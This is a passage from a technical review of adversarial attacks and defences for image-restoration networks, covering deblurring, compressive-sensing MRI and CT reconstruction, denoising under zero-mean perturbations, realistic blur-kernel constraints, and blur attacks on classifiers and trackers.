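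Agnihotri and colleagues then retrained the networks, perturbing half of each training batch with FGSM, a single-step attack, using a budget of 8/255. They left the other half unperturbed so that the networks would still learn to restore ordinary images.

They also tested two intermediate designs between Baseline and NAFNet. Both use NAFNet's simplified channel weighting but keep an activation function. One uses GELU, a smooth function, and the other uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a sharp corner there. The table gives PSNR in decibels, with 20 steps of CosPGD as the attack:

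| Network | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, adversarial training | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 30.25 | 7.59 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 30.37 | 7.85 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 29.91 | 5.81 | 12.30 |
| Intermediate, GELU | 29.93 | 29.00 | 5.72 | 20.15 |
| Intermediate, ReLU | 30.39 | 28.49 | 10.29 | 21.85 |

For Restormer, adversarial training cut the error under attack from about 106 to 21 grey levels. It also lowered PSNR on unattacked pictures by 1.74 dB, as the error rose from 6.4 to 7.8 grey levels. NAFNet lost 2.96 dB on unattacked pictures, and its outputs were still badly damaged under attack. Adversarial training removed most of the ringing, grids and false colours from the outputs, but NAFNet and Baseline still showed some ringing.

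The paper's subtitle calls this "an easy fix", but its discussion is more cautious and describes the restored images as significantly blurry. The reported scores may also overstate how well the defence works. After adversarial training, Restormer scored 24.49 dB at 5 attack steps, 23.48 dB at 10 and 21.58 dB at 20. The second doubling of the steps lowered the score more than the first, so an attack with 250 steps, like the one in 2022, could well do much more damage.

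Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that Restormer benefited most from adversarial training because of its self-attention and larger size. Their table makes the self-attention explanation doubtful. The intermediate GELU network has no self-attention, but adversarial training raised its score under attack to 20.15 dB, close to Restormer's. Baseline differs from this network only in its more complex channel weighting, yet it reached just 12.25 dB. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so chance could account for part of such differences.

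Replacing GELU with ReLU raised the score under attack from 5.72 to 10.29 dB without any adversarial training. The researchers conclude that smooth activation functions contribute to the fragility. Alternatively, ReLU may have made the attack's gradients less useful, since it passes no gradient for negative inputs. One could check this by computing perturbations on the GELU network and applying them to the ReLU network.

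The GELU network's results also show that a short attack can be misleading. With a budget of 2/255, the network scored 25.14 dB after one step of CosPGD, the best of the four ordinarily trained networks in that test. After five steps it scored 8.56 dB, the worst of the four. The researchers had to build both intermediate networks without the original code, and the GELU one hardly sharpened blurry pictures even without an attack, so these results may not carry over to networks used in practice.

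### Newer deblurring models

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a deblurring network in 2025 or 2026. *Beware of Aliases*, from June 2024, seems to contain the latest such experiments. It added one network, FSNet, which restored unattacked pictures better than the paper's modified networks but also became unstable under attack. The figures for Restormer and NAFNet in *CosPGD* and *Beware of Aliases* are the same as in the 2023 paper, and Agnihotri is the first author of all three, so the repeated figures aren't independent confirmation.

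Deblurring networks have since become more accurate. *Adaptive Identification of Blurred Regions for Accurate Image Deblurring* (2025) compares networks on RealBlur-J, a set of real blurred photographs. DeblurGANv2 scores 29.69 dB, MPRNet 31.76 dB, and the paper's own best network 34.09 dB. Several other newer networks also beat MPRNet. A higher score does not imply greater robustness, as the NAFNet results showed.

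Attacks on related tasks suggest that restoration networks are still vulnerable. *Quaternion-Hadamard Network* (2025) describes attacks on networks that remove haze or rain. Ten steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 5 grey levels reduced one dehazing network's score from 29.28 to 10.96 dB. The same attack drastically reduced the performance of rain-removal networks, including Restormer, although a budget of 2 grey levels had little effect on them. Vasilescu and colleagues found that changing a single pixel of a 256×256 image could strongly affect dehazing.

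The 2022 and 2023 results also haven't been repeated on all-in-one restorers, which handle several kinds of degradation with one model. Papers on these models often use "robust" in another sense. In *RAM++* (2025), for instance, it refers to handling extreme degradations and kinds or mixtures of degradation that the model didn't see in training.

Recent deblurring tests of diffusion models use random noise. *Improving Diffusion Posterior Samplers with Lagged Temporal Corrections for Image Restoration* (2026) raised the standard deviation of Gaussian noise in blurred faces from 0.01 to 0.10. PSNR fell only from 25.52 to 25.33 dB for the diffusion method DDRM, and from 25.08 to 24.44 dB for DiffPIR, another diffusion method. Salt-and-pepper noise degraded DiffPIR's results more in *Noise-Adaptive Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems Without Task-Specific Tuning* (2026).

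Stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under attack, and Yu and colleagues have damaged the outputs of diffusion models for super-resolution. Many diffusion deblurrers use a known kernel to keep the result consistent with the blurred image, which might make them as hard to steer towards an unrelated picture as the non-blind networks of 2022. A direct test would need a lot of computation because it would have to compute gradients through many denoising steps.

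## Attack experiments on compressive sensing

Most attacks on compressive sensing target medical scanners. Two of the best-known studies seem to contradict each other. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna et al., 2019) concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) found that standard networks withstood adversarial noise at least as well as a classical method with proven stability.

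### The case for instability

An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients of the image, known as k-space data, and compressive sensing shortens the scan by skipping most of them. A CT scanner measures how much X-rays weaken along lines through the body, and can reduce the radiation dose by using fewer viewing angles.

Antun and colleagues tested four MRI networks and two CT networks that other groups had designed. They describe attacks with tiny perturbations on four of the six:

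| Network | Measurements | Effect of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | 33% of k-space | from plausible false detail to an almost unrecognisable image |
| AUTOMAP | 60% of k-space | noise-like damage that wiped out a small heart drawn on the scan |
| MRI-VN | 15% of k-space, 15 receiver coils | substantial misleading artefacts |
| Med 50 | 50 CT viewing angles | severe artefacts, but less instability than the MRI networks |

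Their attack looks for a change r to the image that maximises

½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term of the objective rewards damage to the output, and the second penalises large perturbations without setting a fixed limit on their size. The researchers chose λ and the number of steps separately for each network. They show the damage in images, without reporting error values.

The researchers also gave the altered measurements to classical sparsity-based methods. Those reconstructions hardly changed, so the researchers attributed the instability to the networks rather than to the difficulty of the task.

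In a second test, they added playing-card symbols and letters to the scans. The CT network Ell 50 lost all of them. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training data contained no such symbols and it was highly unstable under tiny perturbations. Networks that did very well on one test tended to do badly on the other, as one would expect from the null-space bound.

### The case for robustness

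Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks themselves. UNet cleans up a rough first reconstruction, and ItNet is an unfolding network with eight stages. They compared the networks with total-variation (TV) minimisation, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and has the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels.

The experiments perturbed the measurements directly and limited the perturbation's length to a percentage of the measurement vector's length. They used a form of PGD, run from several random starting points, and kept the worst result. They also attacked TV minimisation by unfolding its iterations and computing gradients through them.

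The table gives the reconstruction error as a percentage of the true signal's length, at the highest noise level in each test. The first two tests used random Gaussian measurement matrices, and the other two used Fourier coefficients along lines through the centre of k-space.

| Test | Noise level | Method | No noise | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, 100 measurements of 256 values | 6% | TV | 0.00 | 9.74 | 17.21 |
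| | | UNet | 2.53 | 7.70 | 18.27 |
| | | ItNet | 0.45 | 5.33 | 16.42 |
| Handwritten digits, 300 measurements of 784 pixels | 10% | TV | 15.32 | 34.20 | 50.85 |
| | | UNet | 9.79 | 12.37 | 25.08 |
| | | ItNet | 2.47 | 7.32 | 18.06 |
| Images of ellipses, 17% of k-space | 8% | TV | 0.44 | 5.52 | 20.72 |
| | | UNet | 2.94 | 3.72 | 20.41 |
| | | ItNet | 1.45 | 2.50 | 18.98 |
| Knee MRI scans, 17% of k-space | 2.5% | TV | 8.39 | 8.65 | 12.96 |
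| | | UNet | 8.18 | 8.27 | 9.84 |
| | | ItNet | 7.08 | 7.22 | 9.20 |

ItNet beat TV minimisation under attack in all four tests, even on the piecewise constant signals, which suit TV perfectly. But ItNet was robust only relative to TV. On the ellipses, the attack lowered ItNet's PSNR from 49.63 to 27.13 dB, while random noise of the same strength lowered it only to 44.89 dB. TV's PSNR fell even more, from 60.00 to 26.37 dB.

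TV's proven stability doesn't rule this out, because it only guarantees that the error is at most a constant times the noise, and this constant can be larger than 1. On the piecewise constant signals, TV turned 6% noise into an error of 17%.

The networks were more stable than TV on the knee scans. Assuming the attack's errors are unrelated to the methods' usual errors, the 2.5% perturbation changed UNet's output by about 5.5% and TV's by about 10%. These changes are roughly two and four times the size of the perturbation, compared with about 16 times for the super-resolution network EDSR.

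Under attack, TV blurred the knee scans, whereas the networks kept them sharp but added small vessel-like structures in the outer fat. In the ellipse experiments, strong attacks produced false ellipses in the networks' reconstructions. These also appeared when Genzel and colleagues ran TV on the measurements altered to attack ItNet, so the altered measurements must have contained them.

### Attacking each method separately

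*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) resolved much of the disagreement about classical methods. Antun and colleagues had computed perturbations only for the networks, so they never tested the classical methods against an attack designed for them.

Darestani and colleagues compared four methods on 10 knee scans with a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, U-net and VarNet. The third, ConvDecoder, is an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking images. It starts from random weights and fits them to a single scan. The fourth, ℓ1-minimisation, finds an image that fits the data and has a sparse wavelet transform.

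Attacking ℓ1-minimisation is awkward because its output solves an optimisation problem and has no simple gradient. The researchers adjusted an image and a perturbation together to lower the usual ℓ1 objective for the perturbed measurements while rewarding distance from the true image. They then discarded the adjusted image, kept the perturbation and ran ordinary ℓ1-minimisation on the perturbed measurements.

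Perturbations with a norm of up to 8% of the k-space data's norm harmed every method they were designed for. Those computed for U-net only mildly affected ℓ1-minimisation, and vice versa. The classical methods in the 2019 study could therefore have looked stable even if they were as fragile as the networks.

In these tests, ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the other methods and VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against ranking the methods on these results, because the attack may have come closer to the worst case for some methods than for others.

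Perturbations sometimes transfer between classical and learned methods. Genzel and colleagues found that they transferred from ItNet to TV but not from TV to the networks. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) describes a study in which perturbations computed for classical methods transferred well to learned ones. A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that a method is stable.

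### Noise in training

Genzel and colleagues added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the measurements during training. To test its effect, they trained one ItNet on digits with this noise and one without. The error of the network trained without noise rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise. In a similar CT test, a UNet trained without noise magnified almost imperceptible distortions.

Real scans don't automatically supply this noise. Developers often compute the target image from a full scan, then delete some of the measurements to create the network's input. Any noise in the remaining measurements is also in the target image, so the network never learns to ignore it.

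Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the 2019 study had been trained without noise. A lack of noise can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues state that AUTOMAP's training data included white noise. The amount of noise may matter, and so may AUTOMAP's design, since it learns the entire mapping from measurements to image.

The choice of Fourier coefficients probably also contributed. When Genzel and colleagues switched from radial lines to parallel vertical lines in k-space, both TV and a neural network became less robust, even though the share of measurements rose from 17% to 23%. With vertical lines, vertical features of the image lie closer to the null space. Antun and colleagues also describe line patterns for Deep MRI and MRI-VN.

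### Perturbing the image or the measurements

The two studies also added their perturbations in different places. Antun and colleagues mostly changed the image by r, which changes the measurements by Ar. In *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) argue that such an attack can miss serious weaknesses because it can only produce measurement perturbations of the form Ar.

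Some changes to the measurements can't be produced by changing the image. MRI-VN, for example, receives 15% of k-space from each of 15 coils, or 2.25 measurements per pixel, so most possible changes to its measurements don't correspond to any change in the image. Errors in the forward operator can also cause such changes.

An attack on the image can miss weaknesses even when every measurement change is reachable. Take an image with two values and the forward operator

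A = [1, 0; 0, 0.02]

which records the first value as it is and shrinks the second 50-fold. The exact inverse multiplies the second measurement by 50. Changing the second image value by 0.1 changes its measurement by 0.002, and the inverse turns this back into 0.1, so the method looks stable. Changing the second measurement by 0.1 changes the reconstruction by 5. An attacker could cause the same error through the image, but only by changing it by 5, which would hardly count as a small perturbation.

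How much this choice matters depends on the singular values of A, which are the factors by which A scales a set of independent patterns in the image. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In single-coil MRI, all the nonzero singular values are equal, so any change to the measurements corresponds to an image change of the same relative size, provided the image can take complex values. The Gaussian matrices that Raj and colleagues used had a condition number of about 2, so the choice makes at most a twofold difference for them.

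This difference can't explain why the two studies disagree about MRI. Antun and colleagues restricted their attack to the image, which can only make it weaker, yet they reported the greater damage.

### Size and strength of the attacks

The size of the perturbations might explain more. Antun and colleagues judged by eye whether a perturbation was tiny, while Genzel and colleagues fixed its relative length. Without measured sizes for Antun's 2019 perturbations, one can't tell whether Genzel's networks would also have failed at that size.

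Genzel's attack may also have been too weak to find the worst perturbations. The researchers answer that the same attack did find damaging perturbations for the ItNet trained without noise. That is good evidence that the attack works, although such perturbations may be harder to find for a network trained with noise. For TV, the researchers had to compute gradients through a shortened version of the algorithm, so the figures may understate the damage to TV more than to the networks.

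Darestani's experiment best explains the apparent advantage of classical methods. Training with noise is the best-tested reason some networks hold up better than others, but the 2019 networks differ from Genzel's in too many ways to say how much it contributed. Finding out would require running both attacks on both sets of networks, with the same measured perturbation sizes.

### Training against a second network

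Raj and colleagues also proposed a defence. Adversarial training normally requires a separate attack on every training image, which takes a lot of computation. They instead trained a second network G to produce a perturbation directly from the measurements. The reconstruction network f tries to minimise

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖²

averaged over the training images, while G tries to make the second term as large as possible. A penalty discourages G from exceeding the perturbation budget ε. In each round of training, G gets several updates on small groups of images before f learns from the perturbations.

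For a linear reconstruction, they solved a simpler version of this problem in which one perturbation has to serve for all images. The solution inverts the larger singular values exactly, as usual, but multiplies the measurements belonging to the m smallest ones by a common factor

q = (S₁ + … + Sₘ) / (S₁² + … + Sₘ² + ε²λ/(1 + λ))

where S₁ to Sₘ are those singular values. The number m must be such that q is the largest factor the reconstruction uses. In the two-value example with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, only the second singular value needs this treatment, and

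q = 0.02 / (0.0004 + 0.005) ≈ 3.7

A measurement perturbation of 0.1 now changes the reconstruction by 0.37 instead of 5. But the reconstruction keeps only about 7% of the second image value, the same trade-off as with the regularised filter for a single frequency. Raj and colleagues checked the formula by training a linear network on a badly conditioned 10 × 20 matrix. The learned reconstruction matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4%.

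They then trained nonlinear networks on digits, with 100 measurements of 784 pixels, and on small celebrity photographs, with 1,000 measurements of 12,288 colour values. They compared adversarial training with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, and a method that limits the network's Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training gave the smallest error under attack at every perturbation size tested.

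With Gaussian matrices, adversarial training had about the same advantage at all perturbation sizes, and it reduced the error even without an attack. The other matrices consisted of random parts of a discrete cosine transform and had condition numbers of 8.9 and 7.9. With these, the methods were nearly equal without an attack, and the advantage grew with the perturbation. This fits the linear theory, in which an attacker exploits small singular values.

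None of the alternatives included random noise in the training measurements, so the experiments don't show whether the second network works better than this much simpler remedy, which Genzel and colleagues used.

### When a classifier reads the reconstruction

Genzel and colleagues also tested whether a stable reconstruction protects a classifier applied to it. They reconstructed handwritten digits from 300 Gaussian measurements and classified the results with a small network. The attacker perturbed the measurements to raise the score of a wrong digit above that of the right one, computing gradients through both the reconstruction and the classifier.

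With every reconstruction method, including TV, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over 50 digits, was almost perfect for small perturbations and fell to zero as they grew. In the published example, a person can still recognise a 9 in each reconstruction that fooled the classifier.

The reconstruction changed only slightly, so the classifier was the weak point. A system that detects tumours in compressed scans could fail in the same way, although handwritten digits are much simpler than medical images.

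### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent MRI results look worse for neural networks. Genzel's knee scans came from fastMRI, a public collection of scans, and Buğday and colleagues ran their false-line attack on scans from the same collection, using already trained networks and 150 steps per scan. The attack also penalised changes to the rest of the image. These are the average PSNR values between original and attacked data, where the input score compares simple reconstructions that set the missing Fourier coefficients to zero:

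| Network | Scans | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | knee, several coils | 50.35 | 28.48 |
| U-Net | brain, several coils | 61.72 | 26.00 |
| VarNet | knee, several coils | 50.69 | 31.70 |

If both scores use the same peak brightness, U-Net magnified the perturbation about 12 times on knee scans and VarNet about 9 times, far more than the roughly twofold magnification by Genzel's UNet. The results don't directly contradict each other, because this attack capped the change in each k-space value rather than the perturbation's total length, and the networks were trained differently. But they show that Genzel's findings don't extend to every U-Net trained on fastMRI.

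Buğday and colleagues say that researchers haven't agreed on whether classical methods are more robust. Unfolding networks aren't necessarily as stable as the algorithms they imitate. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) reports that ordinary training made an unfolding network more sensitive to attack, while adversarial training made it less sensitive.

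Outside medical imaging, recent adversarial tests are scarce. Kouni's tests used small colour pictures, and there appears to be no comparable test of the large networks now benchmarked on standard photographs.

### Who could alter the measurements

Darestani and colleagues call an MRI scanner a closed system with no explicit adversary. An attacker would probably need access to the raw data or the software that processes it. Faults such as a failed receiver coil, magnetic field drift or patient movement can also disturb the measurements. These faults aren't optimized to cause the largest error, so attacks on MRI mainly show how badly a reconstruction could go wrong.

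A single-pixel camera is more exposed to outsiders. Its one light detector measures the total light from the scene through each of a series of patterns. Someone could shine a flickering lamp at the scene and change each measurement by a chosen amount. To carry out the attacks described here, they would have to know the patterns and synchronise the lamp with them. The lamp could only raise measurements, whereas these attacks also lower some. Nobody appears to have published such an attack.

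The closest example is an attack on millimetre-wave imagers, which airports use to screen passengers. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, showed how a nearby transmitter could hide or change objects in the image by adding a signal to the scanner's measurements. They tested ten algorithms, including a classical compressive-sensing method, and found the learned ones more robust. They simulated the attack from measured signals because low-cost hardware can't synchronise the transmitter with the scanner precisely enough.

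## Attacks limited to noise and blur that could occur

A limit on pixel changes still allows many changes that no camera would produce. Yan developed an attack on denoisers that keeps one known property of real noise, but for blur only listed a few constraints.

### Zero-mean noise

Brightening a whole picture evenly does little harm, so Yan allows only perturbations with a mean of zero. The attack starts from a noisy picture y, which is a clean image x plus random noise, and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

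‖f(y + δ) − x‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and mean(δ) = 0

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of δ as a vector, so the attack can change a few pixels a lot if it changes the others less. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to δ, and move δ a small step along it.
2. Subtract the mean of δ from every entry.
3. If δ is longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
4. Clip y + δ to the range of valid pixel values.

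Suppose a picture has three pixels and step 1 gives δ = (5, 1, 0). The mean is 2, so step 2 gives (3, −1, −2), which has a length of about 3.74. If ε is 1.87, step 3 halves the vector to (1.5, −0.5, −1), and the mean is still zero.

Yan proves that steps 2 and 3 together give the nearest perturbation to δ that meets both constraints. This isn't obvious, because projecting onto one set and then onto another doesn't usually give the nearest point in both. Yan's proof uses the optimality conditions of convex optimisation, but Pythagoras's theorem is enough. Write δ as p + c, where every entry of c equals the mean of δ. Step 2 then turns δ into p. Since c is at right angles to every zero-mean vector, any zero-mean perturbation z satisfies

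‖δ − z‖² = ‖p − z‖² + ‖c‖²

The last term doesn't depend on z, so the permitted perturbation nearest to δ is also the one nearest to p. The nearest vector to p with length at most ε is p itself if p is short enough, and otherwise p scaled down to length ε. Scaling keeps the mean at zero, so this vector meets both constraints and is the nearest permitted perturbation to p.

The order matters because shrinking (5, 1, 0) first and then subtracting the mean gives about (1.10, −0.37, −0.73). This vector also meets both constraints, but its length is only 1.37, which leaves more than a quarter of the budget unused.

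The proof doesn't cover the clipping in step 4, which can break the zero mean. For example, if a pixel of 253 has a perturbation of +5, clipping reduces the perturbation to +2, and nothing compensates for the difference. Step 2 of the next round restores the zero mean, but the last round ends with clipping, so the final perturbation may not have zero mean. The effect should be small unless much of the picture is nearly black or white.

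### How vulnerable denoisers are

Yan tested DnCNN, a 20-layer denoising network, after training it on Gaussian noise of up to 25 grey levels. These are the results on the 12 greyscale test images after five rounds of the attack, with all strengths and errors in root-mean-square grey levels:

| Gaussian noise | Attack | PSNR of output (dB) | Approximate error of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 32.78 | 5.9 |
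| 12 | 3 | 28.50 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 26.91 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 26.25 | 12.4 |

The two strengths add up to 15 in every row, but the total noise reaches 15 only if the attack has the same pattern as the Gaussian noise. If the two are unrelated, 8 and 7 levels combine to √(8² + 7²), or 10.6. The attack would then have degraded the results with less total noise than the purely Gaussian test, and the denoised pictures in the last row would be further from the clean images than the noisy ones were.

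The pattern of the perturbation across the picture causes the damage, not an unfamiliar noise distribution. The network scored 32.81 dB on uniform random noise of 15 levels, although its training noise was all Gaussian.

These results seem to contradict the five-task comparison by Choi and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. In that comparison, denoising was the only task where attacks had little more effect than random noise. Choi and colleagues compared the change in the output with the change in the input, so a denoiser that passes a perturbation through unchanged gets a ratio of 1 and looks robust. Yan measured the output's distance from the clean image, so leaving the perturbation in place counts as a failure.

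The two sets of results agree when measured the same way. If the attack's effect is unrelated to the denoiser's usual error, the 7-level attack moved the output by about √(12.4² − 5.9²), or 11 grey levels, and the 3-level attack moved it by about 7.6. This means the denoiser magnified these perturbations roughly 1.6 and 2.5 times, far less than the super-resolution network EDSR did, and would score about 1.1 to 1.3 on the index that Choi and colleagues used. Denoisers are therefore harder to attack than other restoration networks, but they still fail to remove adversarial noise. The attack ran for only five rounds, so a longer one might have a larger effect.

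### Whether this noise could occur

Zero mean is a weak condition because it excludes only one direction out of 65,536 for a 256×256 picture. Brightening the left half by 7 levels and darkening the right half by 7 would satisfy it, but the result would not be noise in the usual sense. Yan acknowledges that the perturbation might concentrate around edges or texture, whereas natural noise spreads more evenly.

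Random noise has only a small component in any one direction, so sensor noise would never match the attack by chance. On a picture of this size, a 7-level perturbation is about 119 times as long as the typical component, in the attack's direction, of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15.

Yan justifies the attack partly by pointing out that storing and transmitting an image can slightly change it. Those changes aren't chosen to do damage, so the results mainly show what deliberate tampering could do. The thesis doesn't report the same attack without the zero-mean rule, so it doesn't show how much difference the rule makes. Yan's hybrid adversarial training gets its examples from this attack.

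### What makes a blur kernel realistic

Yan writes that blur kernels usually have nonnegative weights and "satisfy certain types of symmetry". One can check both properties against how a camera collects light.

Each weight in a blur kernel is the share of a point's light that lands on a given pixel, so it can't be negative. The kernel (−0.5, 2, −0.5), which has negative weights, sharpens a picture instead of blurring it.

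The list should also require the weights to add up to 1. Blur moves light around without adding or removing any, so a flat area at 100 grey levels should stay at 100. If the weights added up to 0.9, it would drop to 90. Without this constraint, an attacker could lower the PSNR just by darkening the picture, a kind of change that the zero-mean rule excludes for noise. Normalising the kernel is also standard in blind deblurring, as *Unrolled Variational Bayesian Algorithm for Image Blind Deconvolution* (2021) notes, because it removes a scale ambiguity. Without normalisation, doubling every weight and halving the brightness of the clean image would give the same observation.

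Symmetry means that weights at opposite positions around the centre are equal. This holds for Gaussian blur, for the uniform disc that an ideal out-of-focus lens produces, and for the blur from a camera moving in a straight line at constant speed.

The blur kernel of camera shake is generally not symmetric. Each weight is the fraction of the exposure that the image of a point spends on a given pixel. If it spends 70% of the exposure on one pixel and 30% on the next, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. An attack restricted to symmetric kernels would exclude most of the blur from hand-held cameras.

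Requiring symmetry excludes kernels such as (0, 0, 1), which shifts the whole picture by one pixel without blurring it. Such a shift can lower PSNR a lot although nobody would notice it. For camera shake, one could instead require the kernel's centre of mass to stay in the middle, which prevents an overall shift but still allows asymmetric shapes.

### The nearest permitted kernel

A PGD attack that perturbs the kernel must project it back onto the set of permitted kernels after each step. Yan doesn't give this projection. The following derivation uses the same idea as the zero-mean proof, but it doesn't come from a published attack.

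Suppose that a gradient step produces the kernel (0.5, 0.7, −0.1), and that the permitted kernels are symmetric and nonnegative with weights that add up to 1. Averaging the kernel with its mirror image (−0.1, 0.7, 0.5) makes it symmetric:

(0.2, 0.7, 0.2)

These weights add up to 1.1. The nearest nonnegative kernel with a sum of 1 comes from subtracting the same number from every weight and replacing any negative results with zero, where the number has to make the final sum equal to 1. Here that number is 1/30, which gives

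(1/6, 2/3, 1/6)

To see why this is exact, write the original kernel as s + a, where s is the symmetric average and a is the remainder, here (0.3, 0, −0.3). The remainder is at right angles to every symmetric kernel z, so

‖(s + a) − z‖² = ‖s − z‖² + ‖a‖²

The permitted kernel nearest to the original is therefore also the one nearest to s. The second step maps equal weights to equal weights, so s stays symmetric, and the result meets all the constraints.

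Applying the second step first turns (0.5, 0.7, −0.1) into (0.4, 0.6, 0), and averaging with the mirror image then gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). This kernel also meets the constraints, but its distance from the original is 0.436 instead of 0.428.

An attacker may also have to stay close to a nominal kernel, such as the one a lens normally produces. Suppose the nominal kernel is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and each weight may change by at most 0.1. The middle weight of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) is then below the minimum of 0.7. Raising it to 0.7 makes the sum 1.033, and subtracting 0.011 from every weight to bring the sum back to 1 pushes the middle weight below 0.7 again. Repeating these two corrections moves the kernel toward (0.15, 0.7, 0.15), which in this case is the closest allowed kernel to the original (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

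Such alternation leads to a permitted kernel, but not always to the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method that keeps track of its earlier corrections, finds the nearest. If the budget limits each weight separately, one can also search numerically for the number to subtract, cutting each weight back to its limits during the search.

Another approach uses a formula that always gives a realistic kernel. *Blurring Fools the Network* (2020) describes an attack on classifiers that adjusts only the width of a Gaussian blur and stops when the label changes. Every Gaussian is nonnegative and symmetric, so the attack needs no projection to enforce these properties.

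### Changing the blur in the picture

An attacker could change the blur in a picture as it is taken, for instance by shaking the camera. But a stronger blur destroys information, so a poor restoration doesn't prove that the deblurring network is fragile.

The kernel (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) meets every constraint above. It turns a row of pixels that alternates between 80 and 120 into a row of 100s. A plain grey row of 100s gives the same result, so no restorer can determine from the output whether the original had stripes. An attacker free to choose this kernel could therefore "defeat" any deblurring method by erasing the stripes.

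Evaluations should therefore compare the damage with the best recovery possible from the same blurred picture. Nobody can calculate that limit for photographs, but the result of a strong method given the true kernel is a rough substitute. If an attack reduces a blind network to 20 dB and the method with the true kernel reaches only 21 dB, the blur itself explains most of the loss, whereas a result of 30 dB would show that the network failed to use recoverable information. Yan's noise experiment has a similar control, because the total noise under attack never exceeds that of the Gaussian test.

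No published attack appears to use a kernel chosen within such limits to degrade a deblurring network's output. Gandikota and colleagues tested kernels of several sizes but kept each one fixed while they attacked the pixels. Researchers have used adversarial blur against recognition models, however, and some of those experiments separate the attack's effect from ordinary loss of detail.

### Blur attacks on classifiers

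*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) attacks image classifiers with motion blur. In the least constrained version, each pixel has its own kernel, whose weights add up to 1, with the largest on the original pixel. This version fooled Inception-v3 on 89.2% of images, but the altered images looked noisy rather than blurred.

A more natural-looking version of the attack divides the picture into a main object and a background. Each part moves along a straight line and has a single kernel. The success rate fell to 65.6%, still well above the 34.7% for ordinary Gaussian blur and 30.0% for defocus blur at comparable settings.

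Even this version isn't fully realistic, since its weights can vary over the exposure in ways that a normal shutter doesn't allow. Guo and colleagues therefore set all the weights equal, calculated a direction and distance of movement, and moved a simulated camera accordingly while it photographed 70 cars. The resulting pictures fooled Inception-v3 in 85.3% of cases, but three other classifiers in only 9.7% to 14.6%. This low transfer rate is good evidence that the attack exploited a weakness of Inception-v3, because blur that simply made the cars unrecognisable should have fooled the other classifiers too. A test with a hand-held phone also worked, though the main paper shows it for only one object, a cup.

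The researchers also ran two deblurring networks on the blurred pictures before classifying them. With kernel sizes from 15 to 35, DeblurGANv2 usually cut the success rate of ordinary motion blur by more than half. It always helped less against the adversarial blur, and that help shrank as the kernel grew, possibly because developers commonly make training pictures for deblurring by averaging video frames with equal weights, while the attack uses uneven ones. But the attack targeted the classifier and never used the deblurring network's gradients, so the results don't show how badly a direct attack could degrade the deblurred picture.

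One of the attacks on classifiers in *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a uniform 5×5 kernel, with weights of 0.04, and may change each weight by up to 0.025. The weights stay positive, but the paper states no constraint on their sum, which could range from 0.375 to 1.625. Without a unit-sum constraint, the attack could darken or brighten a picture by more than half.

For larger pictures, the attack used a 15×15 kernel with the same budget of 0.025. The kernel's weights start at only about 0.0044, so the attack can make them negative and sharpen the picture instead of blurring it. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75.78% to 11.33%. The paper doesn't give the accuracy under the plain uniform blur, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the blur, the adversarial choice of weights, or changes in brightness.

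The defence by Nan and colleagues comes closest to a test of deblurring under a kernel attack. It uses a diffusion model to estimate the clean picture and the kernel together, then classifies the result. The estimation step amounts to blind deblurring. The defence raised accuracy from 57.42% to 86.91% on small pictures of traffic signs under the 5×5 kernel attack, but only to 21.48% on ImageNet under the 15×15 attack. Nan and colleagues generated separate attacks for each defence, but these aimed to change the label, and the scores measure classification rather than the quality of the restored pictures.

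### Blur attacks on trackers

*Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) attacks trackers, which follow one object through a video. The attack estimates the real motion between two neighbouring frames and uses it to create images of the scene at 17 instants. The blurred frame is a weighted average of these images, with weights that add up to 1 at every pixel. The attack can change how the motion is spread over the exposure and how much light each instant contributes.

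The table shows the effect on the SiamRPN++ tracker for a standard set of videos. The precision score measures how closely the predicted position matches the true one.

| Blur | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8 |
| Ordinary motion blur | 86.2 |
| Attack on the motion only | 67.6 |
| Attack on the light only | 53.4 |
| Attack on both | 46.1 |

Ordinary blur based on the same motion lowered precision by 1.6 points, while the full attack lowered it by 41.7, so loss of detail alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

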